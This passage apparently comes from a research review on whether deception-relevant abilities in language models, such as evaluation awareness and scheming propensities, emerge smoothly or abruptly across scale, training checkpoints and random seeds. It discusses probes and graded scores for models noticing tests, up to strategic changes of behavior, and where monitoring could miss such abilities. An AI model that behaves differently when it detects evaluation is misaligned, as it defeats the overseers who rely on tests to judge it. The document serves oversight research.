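| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Held and colleagues conclude that the risks tied to competence and influence grow by default in pre-training, while adversarial ones do not seem to. That is a fair summary of the slopes, but the questions measure something quite far from deception. These are base models, which have not been trained to act as an assistant with views of its own, so the score measures only which answer looks more natural to the model after that kind of question. Either answer could look more natural to a model that cannot deceive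 anyone, or to one that deceives very well when a situation calls for it.

The Influence cluster includes a wish to acquire power, while the Scheming cluster includes a wish to acquire power discreetly. Part of the difference between the clusters may therefore come from how a base model reacts to sinister-sounding words.

These curves could have shown a large jump. Suppose five evenly spaced budgets cover the two decades, and the score on one of the six Scheming sets rose from 50% to 100% at the highest budget. If the sets count equally, the cluster's average would rise by about 8 points at that budget, and a straight line through the five averages would slope up by about 3 points per decade, more than 50 times the steepest slope in the Scheming column. A jump of that size probably did not happen, unless another set fell by a similar amount at the same time. A jump on a handful of questions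 would not be visible in the average. The fitted power laws would also smooth out any jump, but Marin has published the models, so anyone can plot each behavior separately.

The narrow range is a bigger problem. The largest of these models was trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which Delphi's accuracy scores begin to differ from chance. The models may understand so little of the questions that their answers depend on a few familiar words. In that case, the line for Scheming is flat because the models are too weak for the test to work. The probability score can detect small shifts that accuracy would miss, and did so in the other three clusters. But a flat slope could mean either that pre-training doesn't push models toward these answers or that these models are still too weak for it to have that effect.

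In a separate experiment in the same paper, Held and colleagues compared how well their models predicted varieties of English from different countries. When they made models larger but trained them on the same amount of text, the gap with American English narrowed for some varieties and widened for others. When they trained a model of fixed size on more text, predictions improved for all varieties together and the gaps stayed the same. If the same holds for other abilities, comparing models that differ only in parameter count can lead to different conclusions about what changes with scale than comparing checkpoints of one model.

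### The distance to the frontier

Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. Delphi's largest run is 200 times smaller than GPT-4's and 5,000 times smaller than Grok 4's, gaps of 2.3 and 3.7 orders of magnitude. Marin successfully forecast loss 2.5 orders of magnitude beyond its data, so forecasting the loss of a model as large as GPT-4 would take no longer an extrapolation. A forecast for Grok 4 would have to extrapolate more than one order of magnitude further than Marin's did.

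A suite can, however, entirely miss abilities that arrive late. An ability that follows the one-decade curve and reaches 50% at 10²⁵ FLOP would have a true success rate of about one in 6,600 at 10²³ FLOP. A tester with 1,000 questions would probably see no successes in any Delphi model, and could not then distinguish this ability from one that does not begin to emerge until 10²⁶ FLOP.

Of the fully open models in the table, Apertus 70B comes closest to the frontier. Its training took 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the estimate for GPT-4 and some 70 times as much as Delphi's largest run. But it allows a less controlled comparison across sizes than Delphi does, because it has only one smaller sibling, which was trained by a different recipe.

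Delphi's models are also base models, which would be a problem for most tests of deceptive behavior. Even frontier models never succeeded on some of Google DeepMind's situational awareness tests, so a base model with 25 billion parameters would probably score close to zero on all of them. If every size scored zero, the results wouldn't show whether the ability emerges smoothly or abruptly. Probes for evaluation awareness in a model's activations do work on base models, so testers could run them on the whole suite.

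Another option is to give every size the same post-training. *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* is a version of the 25-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems. Its success rate on the training problems rose from about 4% to about 29%, which is not a proper test result but does show that these models can learn from such training. But the training is sensitive to its settings. The developer had to make the model's answers less random than the standard settings do, because otherwise this weak base model hardly ever earned a reward on hard problems. Settings that work at 25 billion parameters may fail at 3 billion, and a failed training run would look just like a missing ability. A tester would have to tune the settings at each size, and then the models would no longer share one recipe.

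*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes that since GPT-3, "scaling" has come to mean more parameters, more or better data, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It argues that only pre-training on a fixed kind of text follows clear laws. Single-recipe suites cover only that kind of pre-training, while much of the recent progress in frontier models has come from other sources.

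Even within pre-training, each suite shows the curve for only one recipe. The slopes for Incorrigibility differ more than tenfold between models trained on CommonPile and models trained on Nemotron-CC, although Held and colleagues used the same architecture and training procedure for both. If the data can change a slope that much, they could also move the point at which an ability emerges. A tester who found a smooth rise in Delphi would need to find it again in a suite trained on different data before expecting it in a frontier model, whose training data outsiders haven't seen.

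## Checkpoints saved during a single training run

Researchers can also hold the training recipe fixed by following one model as it trains. Saving a checkpoint requires little more than storage. Checkpoints from one run share the same architecture and number of parameters, and if the training text is public, outsiders know which text the model had been trained on at each point. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of training tokens, so transition width means the same thing along a run as it does across models.

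The main advantage of checkpoints from a single run is their number. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the untrained model at step 0, ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. The last tenfold increase in training steps, from 14,300 to 143,000, contains 129 of these checkpoints.

Checkpoints from a single run show how one model changes as it trains on more text, but most worries about deception concern larger models. The checkpoints help address those worries only if additional training has roughly the same effect as additional parameters.

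### When training time can stand in for size

The best evidence that checkpoints can substitute for finished models of different sizes comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by a team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The paper plots performance against pre-training loss instead of model size or compute. If models with the same loss have the same abilities whatever their size, a half-trained large model can stand in for a finished small one, and checkpoints can fill the gaps between sizes.

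The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. It saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on them. On each test, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve of score against loss. Developers lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, so a checkpoint from early in a long run differs from a model that finished training on the same amount of text. The team therefore also trained 28 smaller models from start to finish on 33 to 500 billion tokens each, and these mostly fell on shared curves too.

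On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, models of all sizes did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved gradually. Those four were MMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the mathematics test GSM8K in English and in Chinese. The team calls these abilities emergent, and they do have a definite starting point, but they did not emerge abruptly. MMLU accuracy, for example, climbs gradually from 25%, so some checkpoints have intermediate scores.

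The team also looked for hidden progress above the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve there, but no model above the threshold scored better than 0.75, which a model can get by spreading its probability evenly over four options: (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The early improvement probably came from models learning not to put high probability on wrong answers, which takes no knowledge of the subject.

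The threshold is less well supported than the shared curves. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four hard tests, so all the evidence for it comes from the checkpoints of three runs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some practice with multiple-choice questions let MMLU scores start to rise at 23 times less compute, so part of what a model gains at a loss of 2.2 may be familiarity with the exam format.

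The figure of 2.2 also can't be applied to another developer's model, because loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it. The team says that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable. It also plotted Meta's LLaMA models, whose scores it had to read off published charts. The points for four sizes mostly fell on one curve, but the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller ones at the same loss early in its training.

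The bigger doubt for deception, which also applied to Delphi's loss forecasts, is that a rare ability hardly affects the average loss. Two models with the same loss could therefore easily differ in that ability.

### A known transition that most checkpoints miss

Induction heads show how an ability can depend on training time and hardly at all on model size. An induction head is a small circuit that copies earlier patterns. If the text contained "A B" earlier and the model reads "A" again, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "B". Researchers think such circuits help models learn from examples in a prompt. One earlier study found that they form after 1 to 3 billion tokens of training, and another found 64 million to 2 billion.

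Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for what sets the timing. They trained small GPT-2-style models while varying the batch size B (how many pieces of text the model reads at each step) and the context size C (how many tokens are in each piece). The number of tokens at which the heads formed closely followed

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

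with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens). For these settings the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 820 million tokens. Six Pythia checkpoints lie between 64 million and 3 billion tokens, and two of them, at about 540 million and 1.1 billion, bracket the prediction. OLMo, a series of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is less useful here. Its developers saved the original model every 1,000 steps, so the first trained checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens, probably too late to catch the event. Aoyama and colleagues concluded that Pythia was the only available family with early enough checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes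 a later release that adds 37 checkpoints from early in the training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The first trained one comes at about 2 billion tokens, later than most of the range from 64 million to 3 billion.

Saving a checkpoint every fixed number of steps always causes this problem. The gap between the k-th trained checkpoint and the next is log₁₀((k + 1)/k) decades:

| Trained checkpoints | Gap, in decades |
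|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 0.30 |
| 10th to 11th | 0.04 |
| 100th to 101st | 0.004 |

The sampling is coarsest early on, when a model is learning its most basic skills, and much finer than necessary at the end. On a logarithmic scale, the gap before the first trained checkpoint is infinitely wide, because the untrained model has read zero tokens. Someone who tested only the original OLMo checkpoints would find copying already in place in the first trained one and could not tell how suddenly it emerged. Pythia's early checkpoints are saved at doubling steps, which keeps the gaps between them at 0.3 decades.

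How abrupt the event looks also depends on the measure. In one of Aoyama and colleagues' models, accuracy at completing repeated patterns rose slightly later than the heads' attention to the correct earlier token. Accuracy does not change when the correct word moves from last place among about 50,000 candidates to second place.

If the formula is right, a comparison of finished models would not show induction heads emerging with size, because any model with at least two layers and ordinary training settings would have them, whether it has 50 million parameters or 7 billion. Checkpoints from a single run would show a sharp rise. An ability can therefore emerge abruptly during training without appearing to emerge across finished models of different sizes. Induction heads also seem to be an exception to the rule that equal loss means equal ability, since they form after the same number of tokens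 in small and large models, even though larger models usually have a lower loss by then.

### The order in which models learn

Checkpoints might show which skills appear before a given ability, even if they cannot be used to predict the model size at which that ability will appear. If models reliably learned certain simpler skills before they could keep a false story consistent, overseers could watch for those skills.

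Language models learn in broadly similar ways. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 checkpoints, including Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also trained 18 models of their own with three different architectures. In all of them, the probabilities the model gave to words first followed how common each word is, then how often it comes after the previous word, then after the previous two, and so on up to sequences of five words.

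The phases overlap. As a model's predictions move closer to the statistics of longer sequences, they move away from those of shorter ones, and they move further away in larger models. That looks more like gradual replacement than a series of steps. But Michaelov and colleagues measured how models predict ordinary words, and two models that predict those words almost identically could still differ in an ability that such predictions rarely require.

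*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests specific skills in ten models: OLMo 2 at three sizes, OLMo 3 7B, Pythia at four sizes, and Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the open LLM360 project. It tests about 20 checkpoints of each model on 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 combine simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A skill counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes 80%.

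The models learned the skills in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then knowledge-based tasks such as translation, and the hardest and most heavily chained tasks came last. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because copying a word is much easier than multistep arithmetic and almost any model would learn it first. The agreement also dropped substantially when the researchers counted a skill as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score.

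The researchers measured the order in which abilities emerged and deliberately did not measure how abruptly they emerged. Their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, more than six times the latest estimate for when induction heads form. At that spacing, copying would look sudden even if it developed gradually.

They also tried to predict how a chained skill would develop without testing it during training. They found the tasks that the model represented internally in the most similar way, and based the prediction on those tasks' learning curves. The predictions were off by about 11 percentage points of accuracy on average, and by 24 points when they used only the simple tasks. The development of a skill's parts was therefore a poor guide to the development of the whole, even when the whole was just two or three text operations in a row. Deception has more parts than that, and nobody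 has a full list of them.

The evidence that models learn the parts of a task before the whole is also mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task came no earlier than either of its parts, but in 19 it came before one part and in 3 before both. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that answer format explains some of these inversions. At one OLMo 2 checkpoint, the model could give the first letter of a word in capitals 81% of the time but the plain first letter only 7% of the time, because the simpler task was stricter about the form of the answer.

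Wang reanalyzed the researchers' released learning curves for four models: Pythia 6.9B, Amber, and OLMo 2 at 1 and 7 billion parameters. The models differ in size, training text, the order of that text, checkpoint spacing and random starting point. Checkpoints from a single run share the same training recipe, but comparing several runs brings the confounders back.

When Wang compared whole learning curves, two models agreed on which of two tasks came first 91% of the time if one task was part of the other, and 78% of the time if the tasks were simple and unrelated. Dependence between skills could explain this gap, but so could the different kinds of task in the two groups. When Wang compared each chained task with its own parts and with unrelated simple tasks, the gap shrank from 13 points to 3, with a range of −3.5 to +9.3 when the tasks were resampled. On a measure based on each task's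 steepest rise, the gap went from +28 points to −7.

The order was still mostly the same across models, so Wang's result weakens the explanation for the shared order more than the evidence that it exists. Without a known cause, the pattern is less useful to an overseer, because it gives little reason to expect the same order in a skill that nobody has tracked.

### Jumps where the training data change

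In most runs, later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in the kind of data they were trained on, as well as the amount. After the main stage of pre-training, many developers add mid-training, a shorter stage of text prediction on a selected mixture of data. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training followed by 100 billion tokens of mid-training, on data the team chose to improve coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Mid-training doesn't change the architecture or the number of parameters.

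*How2Everything* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Its benchmark, How2Bench, tests how well models write instructions for everyday procedures. The table gives OLMo 2 7B's scores, with training steps converted to tokens.

| Point in training | Tokens read | How2Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 9,000 | 38 billion | 0.1 |
| Step 46,000 | 190 billion | 2.6 |
| Step 93,000 | 390 billion | 4.7 |
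| Step 187,000 | 780 billion | 7.1 |
| Step 371,000 | 1.6 trillion | 7.7 |
| Step 743,000 | 3.1 trillion | 8.8 |
| End of pre-training | 3.9 trillion | 10.4 |
| End of mid-training | 50 billion more | 22.3 |
| After post-training | | 27.4 |

The score rose by 5.7 points over the last tenfold increase in pre-training text. Mid-training then added 11.9 points with only 1.3% more text. At the pre-training pace, the same gain would have taken about 120 times as much text. On a plot of score against compute, the mid-training gain would look like a vertical jump. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 shows the same pattern at a lower level, with scores of 1.6 after pre-training, 6.4 after mid-training and 6.0 after post-training.

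The jump reflects the content of the training data rather than the amount. Someone comparing only the finished models of two generations, one with mid-training and one without, could easily mistake it for an effect of scale.

It's also unclear whether the score really jumped, because *How2Everything* tested only the two ends of mid-training. Checkpoints from in between exist and could settle this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, used 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, the earliest after 5 billion tokens. If How2Bench scores climbed steadily across those 12, the change would be fast but gradual. If nearly all the gain came by the first, the new data probably brought out something the model could almost do already.

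### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3

The same question applies to evaluation awareness, the deception-relevant ability that researchers can most easily look for inside a model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) tested six open-weight models, including Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters. They compared Olmo 3 at four stages: the base model; the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers; the model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to favor better answers over worse ones; and Think, the final reasoning version.

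They built their probe the same way as the studies of released models. Their training data was 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, which differ only in whether the model is talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They then tested how well the resulting direction separated 100 real user chats from 100 prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7 in every model.

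The base versions of Olmo 3 already separated the two kinds of prompt. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then changed little. The direction also shifted considerably during SFT and changed little afterward. Heidari and colleagues compared directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Among SFT, DPO and Think, the similarity was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. Between the base model and the later stages, it was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 for the larger one (about 34 degrees).

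GPT-5.4 also scored 3,000 of the models' written answers to MASK prompts at each stage for awareness of being tested. The scale ran from 0 to 3, where 1 means a weak or ambiguous sign, 2 means explicit awareness and 3 means a strategic change of behavior.

| Stage | 7B, any sign | 7B, score of 2 or 3 | 32B, any sign | 32B, score of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
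| SFT | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Think | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

Heidari and colleagues conclude that models mention tests more often after supervised fine-tuning. The table supports this only for weak and ambiguous signs. Clearer signs were rare at every stage and most common in the base models, appearing in 10 answers at 7 billion parameters and 16 at 32 billion. Base models answered directly, while models with a reasoning mode used it, which gave them more text in which to mention a test. This could explain the rise at the larger model's Think stage.

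A third measure showed yet another trend. Heidari and colleagues added the direction to a model's activations to push it toward "this is a test". The effect on the model's answers grew with each stage in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the 32-billion-parameter model it was largest in the base version.

Comparing the four stages can show which part of training changed a measure. Here, most of the change in the probe's direction came during supervised fine-tuning, and the base results show that some of the signal existed before post-training. But the stages provide very little evidence about whether evaluation awareness emerges smoothly. They are steps in a procedure that use different data and methods, so the gap between Base and SFT can't be measured in decades, and a transition width can't be calculated. The three later stages nearly coincide, which leaves only the change from Base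 to SFT to examine. That change could have been a steady drift across all of fine-tuning or a jump in its first few hundred steps.

The base model is no better as a starting point, because it has already gone through pre-training, mid-training and a further stage on long documents. The comparison would look the same whether its ability to separate tests from real chats grew over trillions of tokens or arrived during mid-training. Part of the signal may also reflect style, because MASK prompts and user chats differ in topic and length, although the paired prompts used to build the probe were matched.

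Researchers have started to look for related signals during pre-training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on Olmo 3 checkpoints, using up to a million labeled examples. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of training and 0.105 at the end of the second, then was 0.111 in the released base model. If the second stage is mid-training, as the order in the Olmo 3 report suggests, the error fell by 30% during that stage while the amount of training text grew by less than 2%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the error fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the first stage and 0.072 in the base model.

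These probes had a different purpose from the evaluation-awareness ones, and a falling error means that a property has become easier to read from the activations, not necessarily that the model uses it more. But the method would apply directly to evaluation awareness. The Olmo 3 team released all of its intermediate checkpoints, so anyone could run the 16-pair probe on them, sampling more checkpoints around each change of data, and see whether the signal builds up throughout pre-training or appears when the data change.

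## One training run per size, and the part played by chance

Checkpoints show when one training run acquired an ability. A second run with the same recipe but a different seed might acquire it at a different time or never. Changing the seed usually changes the order of the training text as well as the starting parameters. Few people repeat a large run. When planning Pythia, Biderman and colleagues decided to train one copy of each model because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. Frontier runs cost far more, so each frontier generation is in effect a single sample of the models its recipe could have produced.

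### Same recipe, different abilities

Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models per size to see how much chance affects the results. Their paper, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They argue that when an ability seems to emerge abruptly, some models of the same size have it and others don't, and the share that have it changes gradually with size.

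In the main experiment, the team trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. It trained 200 models at each size, changing only the random seed. Larger models had either more layers or more attention heads, the components that decide which earlier tokens a model draws on. At many sizes, some runs did well and others failed, with few in between. The most common result jumped at a certain size, so a plot with one model per size will usually show a jump. The average over all 200 runs rose much more smoothly, as did the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right.

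The odds of a run succeeding did not always rise gradually with size. Below a minimum size, no run succeeded. The first successes came at three layers or at two heads per layer, where the runs already fell into two clear groups. In a second task, counting, the share of successful runs fell over a range of sizes before rising again.

The team also tested whether the split came from all-or-nothing scoring. It replaced exact match with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over the test problems. The runs still formed two clusters, even though this score has no cutoff that could create them.

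Retraining real language models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the team overwrote the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with random numbers. It then trained 80 such copies on each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions.

| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy of the 80 copies on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly 0% for most |
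| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | About 25% or more for all |

Guessing gets 25%, so a score near zero means that the model did not answer in the required format. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a copy learned the format. At the 10% mixture, copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 all scored around 25% or better, so the larger model reliably learned something that only some copies of the smaller one did. The 0.5-billion-parameter copies also split on a continuous loss for MMLU, but their ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer watching only that loss would not have known which copies had failed. However, all the copies shared the rest of their pretrained parameters, so the experiment shows how chance affects relearning an ability and may not show how much separate full runs would differ.

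The grammar experiment trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which requires moving the "does" that belongs to the main verb. A simpler rule moves the first helping verb in the sentence and gives the wrong question. The training questions fitted both rules, but the models also learned to copy a separate set of sentences, some of which hinted at the right rule. With hints in 90% of those sentences, three-layer models scored around 70% on questions where the rules disagree. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule consistently, and the random seed determined which.

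The grammar experiment is the closest of these to the problem of propensity, because training that can't distinguish an honest answer from an undetected lie is also consistent with two rules. But the grammar result isn't evidence that the random seed determines whether a model is honest or deceptive.

### Five sizes, one run each

Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs acquire an ability at five successive sizes. A developer trains one model at each size, and the outcomes are independent. The results can show a single clean jump in four ways, each with the ability absent from every model below some point and present in every model above it.

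| First model with the ability | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 8.5% |
| Third | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 19.8% |
| Fourth | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 19.8% |
| Fifth | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 | 8.5% |
| Any of these | | 56.7% |

The developer sees a clean jump about 57% of the time, although a model's chance of having the ability rises by 20 percentage points at every step. In 41% of cases, some model lacks the ability when a smaller one has it. In the remaining 2%, all five models have it or none does.

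A fixed threshold within this range would produce a clean jump every time, so seeing one favors a fixed threshold over gradual odds by a factor of only 1.8 (1 divided by 0.567). A reversal would be much stronger evidence, because it would rule out a fixed threshold if the recipe was the same. To measure the odds directly, the developer would have to repeat runs, and even ten at the middle size would leave a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

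It is fair to assume that chance acts independently at each size in a research suite, because the same seed number produces unrelated starting parameters at different sizes. The assumption is less safe for a developer's flagships, which may share data or be trained on an earlier model's outputs. At the opposite extreme, a single random draw could apply to the whole lineage, so that the ability appears as soon as its odds pass a level fixed at the start. A clean jump would then occur in 80% of lineages, while 10% would have the ability from the first model and 10% would never get it.

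### Fifty runs of Pythia

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, that makes ten seeds per size, all with public checkpoints. The team found training largely stable. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests varied little between seeds, and larger models consistently did better on the tests where any model beat chance. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. A developer would probably notice such spikes and restart the run.

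In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion using models of the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each. They tested narrow skills on single prompts, such as repeating a list of numbers, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people a sentence refers to. A model had the skill if, at the end of training, it ranked the correct next token first. They then searched earlier checkpoints for the point where it began to do so.

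Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the list, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Runs learned the skill at different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

The cause seems to lie in the attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint with a skill and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, changing nothing else. Replacing the patterns in the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the jump. To repeat a list, for instance, a model needs one head that looks at the previous token and another that finds the earlier copy.

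This also suggests why the odds might rise smoothly with size. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so more heads mean a better chance that one succeeds. As a simple illustration, if each head has a 5% chance of finding the one pattern a skill needs, the chance that at least one of H heads finds it is 1 − 0.95^H:

| Heads | Chance that the model acquires the skill |
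|---|---|
| 8 | 34% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 32 | 81% |
| 64 | 96% |

In this model, raising the probability that a run learns the skill from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many heads, whatever the chance per head, as long as that chance is small. Each run still either has the skill or lacks it. Real skills often need several heads to learn complementary patterns, so the true curve will have a different shape.

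The two Pythia studies conflict less than they seem to. A test with many questions averages over many skills, so good luck on some skills tends to offset bad luck on others. If a test covered 100 independent skills and each run had a 50% chance of acquiring each, the runs' scores would typically differ from the average by only 5 points, though any two runs would disagree on about half the skills. Van der Wal and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern, in which runs with similar scores agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If all four options on a test are equally popular, two such runs would give different answers to about three questions in eight.

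Their method for finding outliers would also miss a skill that half the runs have. They flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the average, but if five runs have a skill and five lack it, every run is only about one standard deviation away.

Baherwani and colleagues found that a skill could arrive at different times on different prompts, so passing one prompt doesn't clearly show that a model has the skill. All ten 410-million-parameter models passed the original prompt, but a check limited to models that answered every one of several copying prompts correctly lists only seven. Some features of training do recur across seeds, however. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), all nine 160-million-parameter runs tested went through a stage of below-chance accuracy on a task with repeated names, although the lowest accuracy was 15% in one run and 36% in another.

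If success at deception depends on a few particular skills, those narrow skills are probably a better guide than average benchmark scores. Suppose deception requires five skills and each run has an independent 80% chance of acquiring each one. Only about a third of runs would acquire all five (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and their average benchmark scores might look the same as those of the other runs. If any one of the five were enough, nearly every run would succeed.

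### Whether chance matters less at larger sizes

The best evidence above toy scale comes from Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models at Meta, each on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order but with different starting parameters. The standard deviation between runs was below one point on 12 of 14 test scores. The two exceptions were tests with fewer than 200 questions.

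However, the ten runs ended before the models acquired the one ability in the study known to emerge abruptly, answering MMLU questions in the usual format. They were still at chance on it. When the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its accuracy and its score on a continuous measure both jumped at about 800 billion tokens. The study doesn't show whether ten such runs would have jumped at the same time.

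*Physics of Language Models* (2025) suggests the opposite. It trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and their scores on most of its benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds, even when only the starting parameters differed. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were fairly stable in both studies, so the choice of benchmark explains part of the disagreement.

Other work suggests that results from small models overstate the role of chance in larger ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of Pythia runs that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions slowly grew more alike, while the smallest models' never did. But predictions of rare words ended up less alike than before training. Abilities that ordinary text seldom requires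 could plausibly diverge between runs in the same way, although the study did not test such abilities.

Small models are also more sensitive to their training settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that about 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Varying the settings is different from varying the random seed, but a small model whose settings are only just good enough may fail for reasons that would not affect a large one.

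These results show that a given ability becomes more reliable as models grow. Chance may still matter at the frontier, though, because larger models also begin to acquire harder abilities. Qwen2.5 was reliable at 1.5 billion parameters on a format where the 0.5-billion-parameter copies differed, but copies of the larger model might well have differed on something harder. If deception-relevant abilities work the same way, chance matters most at the sizes where they first become possible, which are the sizes an overseer cares about. Baherwani and colleagues say it remains open whether their findings hold above a billion parameters or for more sophisticated abilities.

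### The odds and the next release

The odds that a model has an ability can therefore rise smoothly with size, even if the ability appears abruptly in one developer's models. The odds matter most to someone setting rules for a whole industry. Suppose four developers each train a model at the smallest size in the example, where the odds are 10%. The chance that at least one model has the ability is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. At the second size it is 76%, although most models of that size lack the ability. A rule that takes effect only at the size where a typical model has the ability would probably come too late.

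The jump matters more to someone watching a single developer's releases. If the second model lacks the ability, the third has a 50% chance of having it, and there may never be a weak version to catch, even though the odds rise gradually. The first model to succeed may still be imperfect, since the successful runs in the addition experiment also became more accurate with size.

Finding that one run lacks an ability also reveals little about other runs of the same size. The true share of runs with the ability could still be as high as 95%, by the same calculation that gave the limits for small tests. If ten runs all lack it, the limit falls to about 26%. The plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* warns against judging what models of a given size can do from a single model. An overseer should repeat the deception tests whenever a developer retrains a model from scratch,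 even with the same recipe.
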